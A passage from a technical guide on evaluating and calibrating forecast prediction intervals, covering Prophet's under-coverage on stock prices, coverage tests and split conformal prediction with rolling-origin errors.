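No method reached 90% coverage. Two stayed close to 85% at every horizon, but Prophet's coverage started at 69% and fell by more than 10 points. Prophet's coverage fell for every stock, and its intervals hardly widened for any of them. The next table gives each stock's figures for one and five days ahead, with average widths in dollars.

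| Stock | Prophet's coverage | Prophet's width | Width with betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 64.3% → 53.3% | 14.0 → 14.2 | 21.8 → 27.5 |
| Meta | 69.0% → 60.8% | 31.6 → 32.1 | 54.9 → 63.5 |
| Microsoft | 71.9% → 61.2% | 21.1 → 21.5 | 32.2 → 39.4 |
| Netflix | 70.5% → 59.9% | 55.3 → 55.4 | 78.7 → 105.2 |
| Walmart | 71.4% → 58.6% | 9.1 → 9.2 | 13.5 → 16.9 |

Prophet's simulated trend adds almost no width over a few days, so nearly all of the interval comes from the noise term. If the errors are normal, 69.4% coverage from a 90% interval means that they are 1.6 times as spread out as Prophet assumed, and 58.8% means 2.0 times. The betting intervals were close to these ratios, averaging about 1.5 times the width of Prophet's at one day and 1.9 times at five days, slightly less than needed.

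Most of the shortfall was therefore there from the first day. A share price behaves roughly like a random walk, so a forecast that started from the latest price would have errors about 2.2 times as large after five days as after one. Prophet's errors grew by only about 25%, because they were already large on day one. Its curve doesn't pass through the latest price. If *a* is the variance of the gap between the curve and the latest price, in units of one day's price variance, then

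(*a* + 5) / (*a* + 1) ≈ 1.25²

which gives an *a* of about 6. The curve was typically about 2.5 daily price moves away from the latest price before the forecast had even begun.

Podkopaev and colleagues do not report the interval width they set in Prophet. If they left it at the default of 80%, the shortfall would be 11 to 21 points instead of 21 to 31. Each horizon also always falls on the same weekday, so every five-day forecast is for a Friday. The steady fall in coverage across all five stocks makes a weekday effect an unlikely explanation, but the design cannot rule it out.

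### A study that found complete coverage

*Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (Shapiro and Panvelwala, January 2026) appears to contradict the stock results. Shapiro and Panvelwala fitted Prophet to the logarithm of Tesla's share price up to the end of 2023 and forecast all of 2024. They report that the 95% interval contained 100% of the actual prices.

| | Podkopaev and colleagues | Shapiro and Panvelwala |
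|---|---|---|
| Series | Five share prices | One share price |
| Origins | About 235 per stock | One |
| Horizons | One to five trading days, separately | Up to a year, averaged together |
| Stated nominal coverage | 90% | 95% |
| Empirical coverage | 69.4% falling to 58.8% | 100% |

The two results are compatible. Prophet's trend variance grows with the cube of the horizon, so intervals that are too narrow a week ahead can be far too wide many months ahead, especially after large past changes in the trend. Prophet's point forecasts for Tesla were worse than those of every competing model, with a root mean square error of 0.098 against 0.064 for the ARIMA models. The complete coverage therefore came from wide intervals rather than accurate forecasts, and Shapiro and Panvelwala also interpret it as a sign that the intervals were too wide. Because the forecasts all share one origin, the 100%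 coverage is little more evidence than a single covered observation.

The nominal coverage is doubtful too, because the model specification that Shapiro and Panvelwala print doesn't set an interval width, and Prophet's default is 80%. In their other result, for daily retail sales in 2017, Prophet covered 83.8% of values, which is 11 points too low for a 95% interval but slightly too high for an 80% interval.

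The study's data also has problems. Its Tesla series has 2,609 daily prices, which is exactly the number of weekdays from 2015 to 2024, although the US stock market was open on only about 2,516 of them. The study gives 15 December 2024 as the download date for prices that run to 31 December. The retail series supposedly counts total units sold, but its minimum is 316.51 units. It is unclear what data the models were tested on, so neither coverage figure deserves much confidence.

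### How far to trust a coverage figure

If an interval has a true coverage of p and the forecaster checks it against K independent results, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√(p(1 − p) / K)

With 11 results and a true coverage of 80%, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 12 percentage points. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 256 results. For a 95% interval, the standard error with 11 results is 6.6 points, but that understates how hard it is to judge coverage from so few results, because a correct 95% interval contains all 11 values 57% of the time.

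Exact binomial probabilities lead to the same conclusion. A correct 80% interval contains at least 7 of 11 values about 95% of the time, so any measured coverage from 64% to 100% at a single horizon is consistent with a correct interval.

Longer horizons give a forecaster fewer independent results. Five years of data contain about 260 separate one-week forecasts, enough to estimate coverage with a standard error of 2.5 points, but only five separate one-year forecasts. Reaching the same standard error for one-year forecasts would take 256 years of data. Pooling many series can help, but less than their number suggests if they move together. The five stocks together have nearly 1,200 results per horizon, but a bad week for the market affects all five.

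#### Overlapping forecasts

Overlapping forecasts give less information about coverage than the same number of independent ones. If forecast errors build up like a random walk and a new forecast starts every 180 days, neighbouring one-year forecasts share 185 of their 365 steps, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.5. By this rough calculation, 11 such forecasts measure coverage about as precisely as eight independent ones. If the forecasts also share a wrong slope, the equivalent number is lower.

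Pooling neighbouring horizons creates a bigger problem, because errors within one forecast tend to persist. The first row of the Manning example pools about 400 results. If they were all independent, the standard error would be 2 points, and the 12-point shortfall would be very strong evidence of under-coverage. If each origin's 37 days counted as one result, the standard error would be 12 points, and the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

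The truth lies in between and depends on the correlation ρ between hits within the same forecast. With n results per origin, pooling is worth

total results / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. If n is 37 and ρ is 0.2, the 400 or so results are worth about 50, and the standard error is nearly 6 points. The shortfall is then about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 21, and the standard error is almost 9 points.

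A forecaster can estimate the standard error of average coverage without knowing ρ by calculating each origin's coverage over the chosen horizons, taking the standard deviation of these values and dividing it by the square root of the number of origins. If the coverage of 11 origins has a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of their average is 9 points. This method allows for any dependence within a forecast but treats the origins as independent, so the standard error is slightly too small when their forecast periods overlap.

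The stock results are more reliable. With about 235 separate weeks, the standard error of coverage for one stock is around 3 points. Prophet's coverage fell at least 18 points short of 90% for every stock at every horizon, which is too much for sampling error to explain.

### Testing for runs of misses

A correct average is not enough if the misses come in runs. Christoffersen proposed three tests that treat the results as a sequence of hits and misses, without any reference to the model behind them. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, describe the hypotheses:

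- Unconditional coverage: misses happen as often as they should, such as 20% of the time for an 80% interval.
- Independence: a miss today doesn't change the chance of a miss tomorrow.
- Conditional coverage: both of these hold, so the chance of a miss is always the nominal one, whatever happened before.

Each test compares how well two descriptions fit the sequence. For unconditional coverage, let α be the nominal miss rate and m the observed one. The test statistic is

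LR = 2 × [misses × ln(m/α) + hits × ln((1 − m)/(1 − α))]

If the interval is correct and there are enough results, LR exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. With only 11 results for an 80% interval, six hits and five misses give an LR of 3.6, so the test would not reject the interval even though its measured coverage was 55%.

The independence test estimates two miss rates, one for days after a hit and one for days after a miss, and checks whether they fit the data much better than a single rate. Suppose an 80% interval misses 50 times in 250 days, exactly as often as it should. It misses on 25 of the 50 days after a miss, but on only 25 of the 200 days after a hit. The unconditional statistic is zero, but the independence statistic is about 30, far above 3.84. The conditional coverage statistic is the sum of the two, and the forecaster compares it with 5.99.

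These tests suit forecasts for one step ahead. The MATLAB function *CHRISTOF* (Weron, 2007), for example, takes intervals calculated one step earlier. If a shop issues a five-day forecast every day, neighbouring forecasts share four of their five days, and misses come in runs even when every interval is correct. The forecaster can avoid this by testing only every fifth forecast. The weekly stock forecasts don't overlap, so the forecaster could apply the tests to each day of the week separately.

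Christoffersen's independence test compares only consecutive results, so it can miss slower patterns. Dumitrescu and colleagues instead divide the sequence into blocks, count the misses in each and test whether the counts follow a binomial distribution. In 250 forecasts with an 80% interval, blocks of 25 should have five misses each on average, with a standard deviation of two. Several blocks with no misses and several with ten would indicate that the interval is too wide in some periods and too narrow in others. Dumitrescu and colleagues also cite Clements and Taylor, who extended the tests to detect misses that recur at a fixed interval, such as every weekend.

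Small samples are a problem here too, because the critical values 3.84 and 5.99 are accurate only for long sequences. In simulations with small samples and a 1% miss rate, Dumitrescu and colleagues found that Christoffersen's joint test rejected correct intervals less often than it should. Wallis (2001), in *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, reformulated the tests as comparisons of counts in a table, so that exact probabilities can be calculated for small samples.

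### Counting width as well as misses

A forecaster can always raise coverage by widening the interval, so coverage alone is a poor way to choose between methods. The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width. For an interval from l to u with a nominal miss rate of α, and an actual value y, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest limit, if y is outside)

Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance outside the interval costs ten units of width.

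The first forecast interval in the Manning example runs from 8.424 to 9.496, and the actual value is 8.242. The width is 1.073 and the value is 0.181 below the lower limit, so the score is 1.073 + 10 × 0.181, or about 2.88. Four days later, the interval has a width of 1.021 and the actual value is only 0.013 below it, so the score is 1.15, although both days count equally as misses in the coverage.

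The factor 2/α rewards an interval whose actual coverage matches its stated coverage. Raising the upper limit by a small amount adds that amount to the width every day, but it reduces the penalty by 2/α times that amount on days when the actual value is still above the limit. These effects balance on average when the actual value has a probability of α/2 of being above the upper limit, and the same reasoning gives a probability of α/2 of being below the lower limit. The table shows the average score for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.

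| 80% interval | Actual coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct width | 47.8% | 4.44 |
| Correct width | 80.0% | 3.51 |
| Twice the correct width | 99.0% | 5.16 |

The average score is in the units of the series and rises with the horizon even for a perfect method, because errors grow. It is useful for comparing methods on the same series at the same horizon, but coverage shows whether an interval is too narrow or too wide, which a single score doesn't.

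### What the shape of the curve suggests

Each cause of under-coverage tends to leave a different pattern in the grid of results. Several causes can act at once, so the patterns below are starting points for a diagnosis.

| Pattern | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low from the first step | Residuals that understate future errors, growing noise, or a curve that ignores the latest values | Whether the last residual before each origin predicts the first error |
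| Falls with the horizon | An error in the slope, a drifting level, or simulated trend changes that are too small | Whether errors grow faster than the interval's width |
| Rises above nominal with the horizon | A trend that is too flexible, or an old jump that the model treated as changes of slope | Whether the trend accounts for most of the width |
| Dips on certain dates | A missing event effect, a yearly pattern from too little data, or noise that varies with the season | Coverage by calendar date instead of horizon |
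| Misses mostly on one side | A recent change of trend or level, a wrong capacity, or skewed errors | The number of misses above and below |
| Misses concentrated in a few origins | A change shortly before those origins | Coverage for each origin |

The stock forecasts combine the top two patterns. Coverage was low on day one because the curve was already far from the latest price, and it fell further because the errors grew but the intervals didn't widen. An analyst who looked only at the fall would blame the simulated trend, although most of the shortfall was already present on day one.

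Coverage can also rise with the horizon. Wallis evaluated the Bank of England's fan charts, which show ranges for its forecasts. The current-quarter ranges were well calibrated, but the charts widened too quickly, so the one-year-ahead ranges were less accurate. They also allowed too much for upside risks.

Even for the same model, coverage can fall with horizon on one series and rise on another. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, tested 80% intervals from Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model, on four daily or similar series. For Colorado River flow, average coverage fell from 82% at one to four steps ahead to 70% at nine to sixteen. For nitrogen dioxide levels in Pasadena, it rose from 80% to 83%. A correction that widened every interval by the same factor at each horizon would fail on at least one of these series.

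Drops in coverage on certain dates are hard to identify on a curve by horizon, especially when the origins fall in only two seasons, as in the Manning example. A drop about 40 days ahead could come from the horizon or from the start of the American football season in September, about 40 days after the summer origins. Grouping the results by date separates the two explanations only if the results include forecasts of that date at different horizons.

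The forecaster can check for one-sided misses by counting those above and below the interval. If the interval is correctly centred and the misses are independent, a split of 16 to 4 or more uneven among 20 misses happens about 1% of the time. But a run of misses from the same origin should count roughly once, so the six misses below the interval in February 2010 are weak evidence that Prophet's forecasts for this series are generally too high.

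An average coverage of 68% over 11 origins could mean that coverage was about 68% at every origin, or that it was 100% at seven origins and 12% at the other four. In the first case, the intervals are always somewhat too narrow, and widening them would help. In the second, they work well most of the time and fail when something changes. Widening them enough to cover those failures would make them far too wide at the other seven origins.

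### Errors that cancel out in the average

Average coverage close to nominal can also hide periods of low coverage. Cho and Matteson tested 80% intervals from three pretrained models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, on daily bike rentals in the Washington area. At one to four steps ahead, average coverage was between 78% and 80%, but over some windows of 100 consecutive forecasts it fell below 60%. The models' errors were larger in summer, when demand peaks, and the intervals did not widen enough.

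They summarise this variation as the typical distance between each window's coverage and 80%. For the three models, this distance was between 7 and 8 percentage points at the shortest horizons. Even a perfect interval would show a distance of about 4 points for windows of 100 independent results, and more if the results were correlated. The observed distance is about twice that minimum, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

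Coverage errors can also cancel out across horizons. Setting `rolling_window` to 1 in Prophet gives a single coverage figure for all horizons. If the coverage of 80% intervals rises steadily from 60% on the first day to 100% after a year, that figure is 80%, even though the intervals are too narrow for decisions about next week and too wide for decisions about next year.

Errors at the two limits of an interval can also cancel out. Suppose an 80% interval is too high and too wide, so that 20% of values fall below it and none fall above. Its coverage is still exactly 80%. A shop that uses the upper limit to avoid running out of stock would never run out, but it would carry more stock than it needs. If the interval were too low instead, with 20% of values above it, the shop would run out on 20% of days, twice as often as it planned. The forecaster can detect these errors by comparing the share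 of values below the lower limit with 10% and the share below the upper limit with 90%.

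## Setting interval width from past forecast errors

Rolling-origin evaluation produces a list of real forecast errors for each horizon. If a 95% interval covers only 70% of values 30 days ahead, the forecaster can use the 30-day errors to work out how wide the interval should have been. The simplest fix is to keep the model's point forecast and replace its interval with one whose width comes from the ranked errors.

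### Empirical intervals

Williams and Goodman used past forecast errors to set interval widths for business telephone lines in 1971. For an 80% interval h months ahead, the lower limit is the forecast plus the 10th percentile of past h-month errors, and the upper limit is the forecast plus the 90th percentile. Percentiles need no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, which in their data was closer to gamma than normal. Chatfield calls their results promising. The width also reflects errors in the parameters and the choice of model, as well as past changes in the series, because all of these contributed to the past errors.

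Much later, Lee and Scholtes (2013) proved in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* that if a series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, the coverage of these intervals approaches the nominal level as data accumulate. This holds for any forecasting model, though a poor model gets wider intervals. The percentiles also correct bias. If past forecasts were typically 20 items too high, both percentiles are about 20 lower than they would be without this bias, so the interval moves down.

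They tested 80% intervals on simulated series of 120 observations. Each forecast used the latest 30 observations, which left 90 past errors for one-step forecasts and 81 for ten-step forecasts. The table gives average coverage one step and ten steps ahead.

| Forecasting model | Model's own interval | Empirical interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 78.7% → 74.0% | 77.9% → 73.0% |
| Correct model, but forecasts one standard deviation too high | 59.5% → 68.7% | 78.2% → 74.1% |
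| Mean-reverting model for a random walk | 78.3% → 67.5% | 77.5% → 71.2% |
| Random-walk model for a mean-reverting series | 79.6% → 91.6% | 78.2% → 76.3% |

Empirical intervals helped most when the model was wrong, but covered slightly less than the model's own intervals when it was right. Their ten-step coverage was below 80% in every case, partly because the percentile rule would give only 78% even with 81 independent errors. Most of the remaining shortfall probably comes from overlap between the forecast periods, since the 81 errors come from only nine separate ten-step stretches.

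Lee and Scholtes also tested nine real exchange rates. Economists disagree about whether these rates wander or return to a mean. One step ahead, the empirical 80% intervals from a mean-reverting model covered between 76% and 84% of values, and the model's own intervals did just as well, at 76% to 83%. At longer horizons, the coverage of the model's intervals depended heavily on which kind of model the forecaster chose, while the coverage of the empirical intervals hardly depended on that choice.

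The proof requires a fitting window of fixed length. With an expanding window, the early errors come from models fitted to little data, so they contain more parameter error than the live forecast will. Prophet's cross-validation function uses an expanding window, so a Prophet user has to write a separate loop to meet this condition and use the same window length for the live forecast. A longer window improves the forecast but leaves fewer past errors. With 120 observations, windows of 20 to 30 worked best, and Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for horizons up to ten steps. A Prophet model with a yearly pattern needs far more observations, because the window alone should cover two years.

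Widths estimated from only a few errors can also be erratic. The interval for 30 days ahead may be narrower than the one for 29 days ahead only because it was set from different errors. Chatfield suggests averaging the estimated spread over neighbouring horizons.

### Multiplying the model's own interval

At a given horizon, an empirical interval has nearly the same width whether the series is calm or volatile. Some models produce intervals that already vary in a useful way, and a forecaster can keep that variation by multiplying the model's half-width by a factor for each horizon. For each past forecast, the calculation is

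ratio = |actual value − centre of the interval| / half-width of the interval

The ratio is the size of a past forecast error divided by the interval's half-width, so a ratio above 1 means the actual value fell outside the interval. In the Peyton Manning example, the first value was 0.718 below the centre of an interval with a half-width of 0.536, so the ratio was 1.34. Four days later it was 1.03. The scaling factor for a 90% interval is roughly the 90th percentile of the past ratios at the same forecast horizon. The factor can be below 1, which helps when the model's intervals are too narrow a week ahead but too wide a year ahead.

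Vercellino (2026), in *TEMPER*, compared this method with simpler ones. TEMPER is a neural forecasting model whose 90% intervals were much too narrow. Vercellino forecast three synthetic series from eight origins, at horizons of 1, 5, 20 and 60 steps. The first six origins supplied the past errors, and the last two supplied 24 test forecasts. Widths and interval scores in the table are percentages of the series' level at the origin.

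| Method | Values covered, out of 24 | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER's own interval | 13 | 6.3 | 29.5 |
| Multiply by 1.5 everywhere | 19 | 9.4 | 19.5 |
| Multiply by 2 everywhere | 22 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| Factor per horizon from past ratios | 23 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| Past absolute errors only | 20 | 21.9 | 22.2 |

The factor per horizon gave narrower intervals and higher coverage than the method that ignored the model's widths, so TEMPER's widths contained useful information. Doubling every interval scored best, but the factors 1.5 and 2 did not come from the past errors, and a forecaster would not have known in advance which one to use. Coverage differed by a single forecast between doubling and the factor per horizon.

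The factors were large because there were so few past errors. Even if Vercellino pooled the three series, each horizon had only 18 ratios. With so few, the rule he used, split conformal prediction, sets a 90% interval from the largest ratio.

### Split conformal prediction

Taking a plain percentile of past errors gives slightly low coverage, even when nothing about the series changes. Split conformal prediction corrects this by choosing a slightly higher rank. For an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α, the steps are:

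1. Fit the model to one part of the data.
2. Forecast the n values in the other part and record the absolute errors. These are the calibration errors.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Find the kth smallest calibration error, q.
5. Make the interval for a new value the forecast ± q. If k is larger than n, the interval is infinitely wide.

In time-series work, rolling-origin evaluation takes the place of steps 1 and 2, and each horizon has its own list of errors.

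The method's guarantee depends on the errors being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n calibration errors and the new error is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. The interval covers the new value when that rank is k or lower. If there are no ties, this happens with probability exactly k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model.

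With 20 calibration errors at one horizon, the half-width of an 80% interval is the 17th smallest absolute error, because 21 × 0.8 = 16.8, which rounds up to 17. Coverage is then 17/21, or 81%. For a 95% interval, 21 × 0.95 = 19.95 rounds up to 20, so the half-width is the largest absolute error and coverage is 95.2%. Taking plain percentiles instead would give the 16th and 19th errors, with coverage of only 76.2% and 90.5%.

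A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 errors. With 18, k is 19, and there is no 19th error. The 11 origins in the Manning example give 11 errors at each horizon, enough for an 80% interval based on the 10th smallest but not for a 95% interval. Setting the upper and lower limits separately from signed errors, to allow for skewness, requires at least 39 errors for a 95% interval because each tail is calibrated at 2.5%.

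#### What a small calibration set costs

The coverage of k/(n + 1) is an average over possible sets of calibration errors, but a forecaster has only one set. If the 20 errors happen to be small, the interval will be too narrow until new errors replace them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets, for independent errors with a continuous distribution.

| Calibration errors | "80%" interval | "95%" interval |
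|---|---|---|
| 11 | 83.3% ± 10.3 points | No finite interval |
| 20 | 81.0% ± 8.4 points | 95.2% ± 4.5 points |
| 100 | 80.2% ± 3.9 points | 95.0% ± 2.1 points |
| 500 | 80.0% ± 1.8 points | 95.0% ± 1.0 point |

With 20 past errors, a 95% interval has about a 12% chance of a true coverage below 90%. Its half-width is the largest of the 20 absolute errors, so a single unusual day, such as a Super Bowl, can set the width of every 95% interval at that horizon. If the errors are normal, the correct half-width is 1.96 standard deviations, but the largest of 20 absolute errors falls outside the range from 1.60 to 2.79 standard deviations about one time in five.

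Pooling errors from neighbouring horizons adds less information than the same number of independent errors would, because errors from the same origin tend to be alike. The Manning data give about 400 errors from the first 37 days of each forecast, but these come from only 11 origins.

### Why time series break the guarantee

Forecast errors from a time series are rarely exchangeable, because large errors tend to follow large errors and their spread can grow over the years. Wang and Girolimetto add that repeated refitting can break exchangeability, because the errors then come from different fitted models.

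When the spread of forecast errors has grown, the new error is more likely to be the largest than any of the old ones. Suppose a forecaster has 20 independent normal errors and the next error comes from a distribution 1.5 times as spread out. A 95% interval based on the largest past error then covers only about 83% of values. A normal-based interval with the old standard deviation covers slightly less, 81%, because the largest of 20 errors is usually more than 1.96 standard deviations.

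The guarantee also applies only to average coverage, so intervals set from a single list of errors can still be too narrow in volatile periods.

#### Long-horizon errors arrive late

A forecaster knows the error of an h-step forecast only h steps after making it. At origin t, the usable errors at horizon h come from forecasts made at t − h or earlier. A shop that forecasts every day can use the error of yesterday's one-day forecast today, but its newest one-year error comes from a forecast it made a year ago.

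Longer horizons have fewer past errors to set the interval width from, and those errors are older. Suppose a shop is growing quickly and the spread of its forecast errors increases by 20% a year. Even if the one-year interval used only the newest errors, it would be about 17% too narrow, because those errors come from the year that just ended and the forecast is for a year from now. A 95% interval would then cover about 90% of values. Including older errors would make the interval even narrower.

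Wang and Girolimetto's R package, *conformalForecast*, handles the delay automatically. The user supplies a function that returns point forecasts from an R model or an outside system. The package calls this function at successive origins, stores each error by origin and horizon, and uses an error only once the actual value is known. It builds intervals with any of five methods and reports their coverage, width and interval score by horizon. When new data arrive, it forecasts only from the new origins and leaves earlier intervals unchanged.

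### How many past errors to use

More calibration errors make the interval's width less noisy, but older errors may no longer describe the present. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, analysed this trade-off for intervals based on the latest m errors from a history of length T. The theory assumes that the distribution of errors drifts gradually and that errors far apart in time are nearly independent. The bound on the gap between actual and nominal coverage has two parts that depend on m:

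a/√m + b × m/T

The first part is noise, where a is at least ½ and larger when errors are correlated. The second is drift, where b limits how much the share of errors below any given size can change over the whole history. There are two more terms, one for errors in estimating the forecasting model and one that becomes negligible when m is large. The sum of the two parts is smallest when

m = (aT / 2b)^(2/3)

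The best window therefore grows with the two-thirds power of the history's length. Suppose a is ½ and the share of errors below any given size can change by up to 20 percentage points over the whole history, so b is 0.2. Increasing the history from 1,000 to 8,000 observations then raises the best window from about 116 errors to about 464 and lowers the bound from 7 percentage points to 3.5.

This bound is too loose to guarantee much, and it overstates the effect of noise on average coverage. If the errors are exchangeable, split conformal prediction with 116 errors has average coverage within one percentage point of the nominal level. Noise mainly makes individual intervals too wide or too narrow, and the interval score penalises both.

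#### What the best windows looked like

Halkiewicz tested 90% intervals on US inflation and unemployment, three financial series and European electricity demand, at horizons of 1, 5 and 22 steps. Using only recent errors gave a better interval score than using all past errors in 31 of 36 comparisons, and the median improvement in those cases was 12.3%. The table compares T^(2/3) with the window that gave the best interval score one step ahead.

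| Series | Length (T) | T^(2/3) | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation | 471 | 61 | 258 |
| US unemployment | 517 | 64 | 212 |
| S&P 500 returns | 6,216 | 338 | 17 |
| Electricity demand | 7,333 | 377 | 1,748 |

The two-thirds rule is a poor guide to the window for any one series. The best window was about four times T^(2/3) for the macroeconomic and electricity series, and a twentieth of T^(2/3) for share returns. Share-price volatility changes so quickly that old errors are of little use. The shortest window Halkiewicz tried was 17.

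Halkiewicz also estimated the power from 93 series in the M4 competition and got 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.81), after allowing for whether each series was yearly, quarterly, monthly, weekly or daily. That is consistent with two-thirds, but the test was partly circular because the candidate windows were all multiples of T^(2/3). Windows picked at random from the list would also have grown roughly in proportion to T^(2/3).

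The method leaves out the "+ 1" in the conformal rank, which lowers coverage noticeably when the window is short. With 17 errors, a 90% interval then uses the 16th smallest, which would give coverage of 16/18, or 88.9%, if the errors were exchangeable. The three financial series had coverage of 88.9%, 89.0% and 88.3%, so the missing correction could explain nearly all of their shortfall. The full conformal rule would use the largest of the 17 errors, giving 94.4% coverage under the same assumption.

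#### The shortfall at 22 steps

Average coverage across the series was 89.3% one step ahead, 89.7% five steps ahead and 87.1% at 22 steps. Unemployment had the lowest coverage, 81% or 82% at 22 months depending on the forecasting model. Halkiewicz attributes the shortfall to a wrong model at long horizons rather than the choice of window, but did not run an experiment to separate the two.

A wrong model alone would not explain the shortfall, because Lee and Scholtes proved that empirical intervals approach the right coverage with any model if the series is stationary. Coverage falls when the errors change over time or when there are too few separate errors, and the unemployment forecasts could have had both problems. If the 22-month-ahead forecasts used the same 212-month window that worked best one month ahead, that window held fewer than ten separate 22-month stretches. With ten independent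 errors and no "+ 1", a 90% interval covers 9/11 of values, or 82%. The match with the measured coverage may be a coincidence, but overlap alone could produce a shortfall of this size.

The algorithm as Halkiewicz printed it also has a problem. It collects errors from the m most recent origins, starting with the one just before the forecast. At a horizon of 22, the actual values for the latest 21 of those origins are still unknown, so a forecaster has to start 22 steps back.

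#### Weighting recent errors more

A forecaster can give old errors less weight instead of dropping them at a cut-off. Weighted conformal prediction sets the interval from a weighted percentile of the errors. The unknown new error is treated as infinitely large and gets the same weight as the most recent errors can have. The weights must not depend on the data. Wang and Girolimetto explain that the loss of coverage then has a limit that depends on how much the distribution would change if the new error swapped places with each old one. Old errors usually differ most from the new one, so giving them less weight can reduce the loss.

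Weighting did not help much in their own example. They used forecasts of electricity prices in New South Wales in April 2026, issued every 15 minutes. They calibrated 90% intervals on the latest 192 errors, which covered two days. The weighted version reduced the weight of each error by 1% for every step back in time.

| Minutes ahead | Equal weights: coverage | Equal weights: interval score | Recent errors weighted more: coverage | Recent errors weighted more: interval score |
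|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90.5% | 58.1 | 91.1% | 57.8 |
| 30 | 90.5% | 81.0 | 90.5% | 87.0 |
| 45 | 90.6% | 99.2 | 90.4% | 109.5 |
| 60 | 90.7% | 118.2 | 90.0% | 132.4 |

Both versions had nearly correct average coverage at every horizon, even though the errors were not exchangeable. But the weighted intervals were wider at all four horizons and had worse scores from 30 minutes on. The two-day window was already short, so giving less weight to older errors mainly added noise. Coverage over stretches of 100 intervals still varied considerably for all five methods in the package. The next section covers the three that react to recent misses.

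### Matching errors to the season

A shop whose errors are three times as large in promotion weeks could keep two lists of errors, one for promotion weeks and one for ordinary weeks. Each list gives the right coverage for its own kind of week, as long as errors within the list are exchangeable. With 100 weeks of errors and a promotion every fifth week, the promotion list has 20 errors, just enough for a 95% interval based on the largest. Keeping a separate list for each month needs much more data. Daily data give 31 errors each December, but those errors share the same fitted trend and yearly pattern. If the forecaster counts each December as one error, a 95% interval needs 19 years of forecasts.

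Manokhin (2026), in *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools*, uses the season in a different way. The method trains no model and builds each forecast from 100 random draws. For next Friday's sales, for example:

- About half of the draws are sales from past Fridays, with recent Fridays more likely.
- The rest are last Friday's sales plus a randomly chosen past error. These errors are the differences between each day in the recent history and the same weekday a week earlier.

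The interval runs between percentiles of the 100 draws. Only the past values are matched by season. The errors come from every day of the week, so a shop with volatile sales on Saturdays and steady sales on Tuesdays would get the same list of errors for both days. Manokhin reduces the share of past values to 30% if there are fewer than three from the right season, and to zero if the series has no season.

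Manokhin tested the method on six public datasets, including electricity use, taxi trips and Wikipedia traffic. Its 95% intervals covered 89% of values on average, compared with 66% for DeepNPTS, a neural network that also forecasts by sampling past values. NPTS, an older method without a neural network, samples past values with more weight on recent ones. It reached 95% coverage but ranked last of the six methods for overall accuracy, so its good coverage probably came from wide intervals.

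The 89% coverage has at least two likely causes besides changes in the series. First, an interval between the interpolated 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of 100 draws covers only about 93% of values, even if the draws come from the right distribution. With 1,000 draws, it would cover nearly 95%. Second, the method uses the same list of one-week differences at every horizon, although a forecast two weeks ahead starts from a value two weeks old. If weekly changes build up like a random walk, the errors at two weeks are about 1.4 times as large as those in the list.

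*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) keeps all the past errors and weights them with a kernel, a function that gives an error more weight the closer its conditions were to today's. If the forecast is for a hot day, errors from hot days count most. The forecaster has to choose how quickly the weights fall. If they fall too quickly, only a few errors count, and if they fall too slowly, the interval hardly adapts to conditions. The choice is harder with many variables, because few past days resemble today in all of them, so He and Yang suggest basing the weights on only the most important ones.

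### Calibrating noise and trend separately

In an additive model, the intervals can be too narrow because the noise, the variation in the simulated trend, or both are too small. One factor per horizon corrects the total width without separating these two sources. A forecaster might prefer one factor for the noise and another for the trend, which would mean two factors instead of 365 for a one-year daily forecast.

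Nobody can observe the noise error and the trend error separately, because each past error is their sum. But they grow differently with the horizon. In Prophet, the noise variance is constant and the simulated trend variance grows with the cube of the horizon, so errors at short horizons mostly reveal the noise and errors at long horizons add the trend. The model for the error variance is

error variance at horizon h = A × (Prophet's noise variance) + B × (Prophet's trend variance at h)

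For the shop with two years of data, σ of 0.05 and λ of 0.02, Prophet's trend variance is almost zero in the first week and 0.00083 after a year. If past errors had a standard deviation of 0.06 in the first week and 0.12 a year ahead, A is 0.0036/0.0025, or 1.44. B is (0.0144 − 0.0036)/0.00083, or about 13, so the simulated trend needs a standard deviation about 3.6 times as large. Six months ahead, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.070, even if the forecaster has few past errors to measure at that horizon.

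Calibrating an interval for each component and adding the half-widths would make the combined interval too wide, because the noise and trend errors partly cancel. In this example, the two 95% half-widths add up to 0.32 after a year, while the correct half-width for normal errors is 0.235. The wider interval would cover about 99% of values instead of 95%.

The two-factor formula depends on Prophet's assumption that trend variance grows with the cube of the horizon. If the level of the series drifts, errors grow earlier than the formula predicts, and the intervals at middle horizons will be too narrow. A forecaster can check this by dividing each past error by the formula's standard deviation and comparing the ratios across horizons. The conformal rank rule can then turn the ratios into an interval without assuming that errors are normal. The ratios that set the final width should come from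 origins that were not used to estimate A and B, and holding out these origins uses up more of a short history.

### Sets for a whole path

A planner can't tell from separate intervals for each horizon how likely the series is to stay inside all of them. Conformal prediction can cover a whole path if the forecaster reduces each past forecast to one number measuring the error over the whole path. The forecaster then ranks those numbers as in the single-horizon case.

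One choice is the largest error along the path relative to its typical size at each horizon, as in Wolf and Wunderli's bands. He and Yang use an average instead:

path score = average over all horizons of (squared error / recent average squared error at that horizon)

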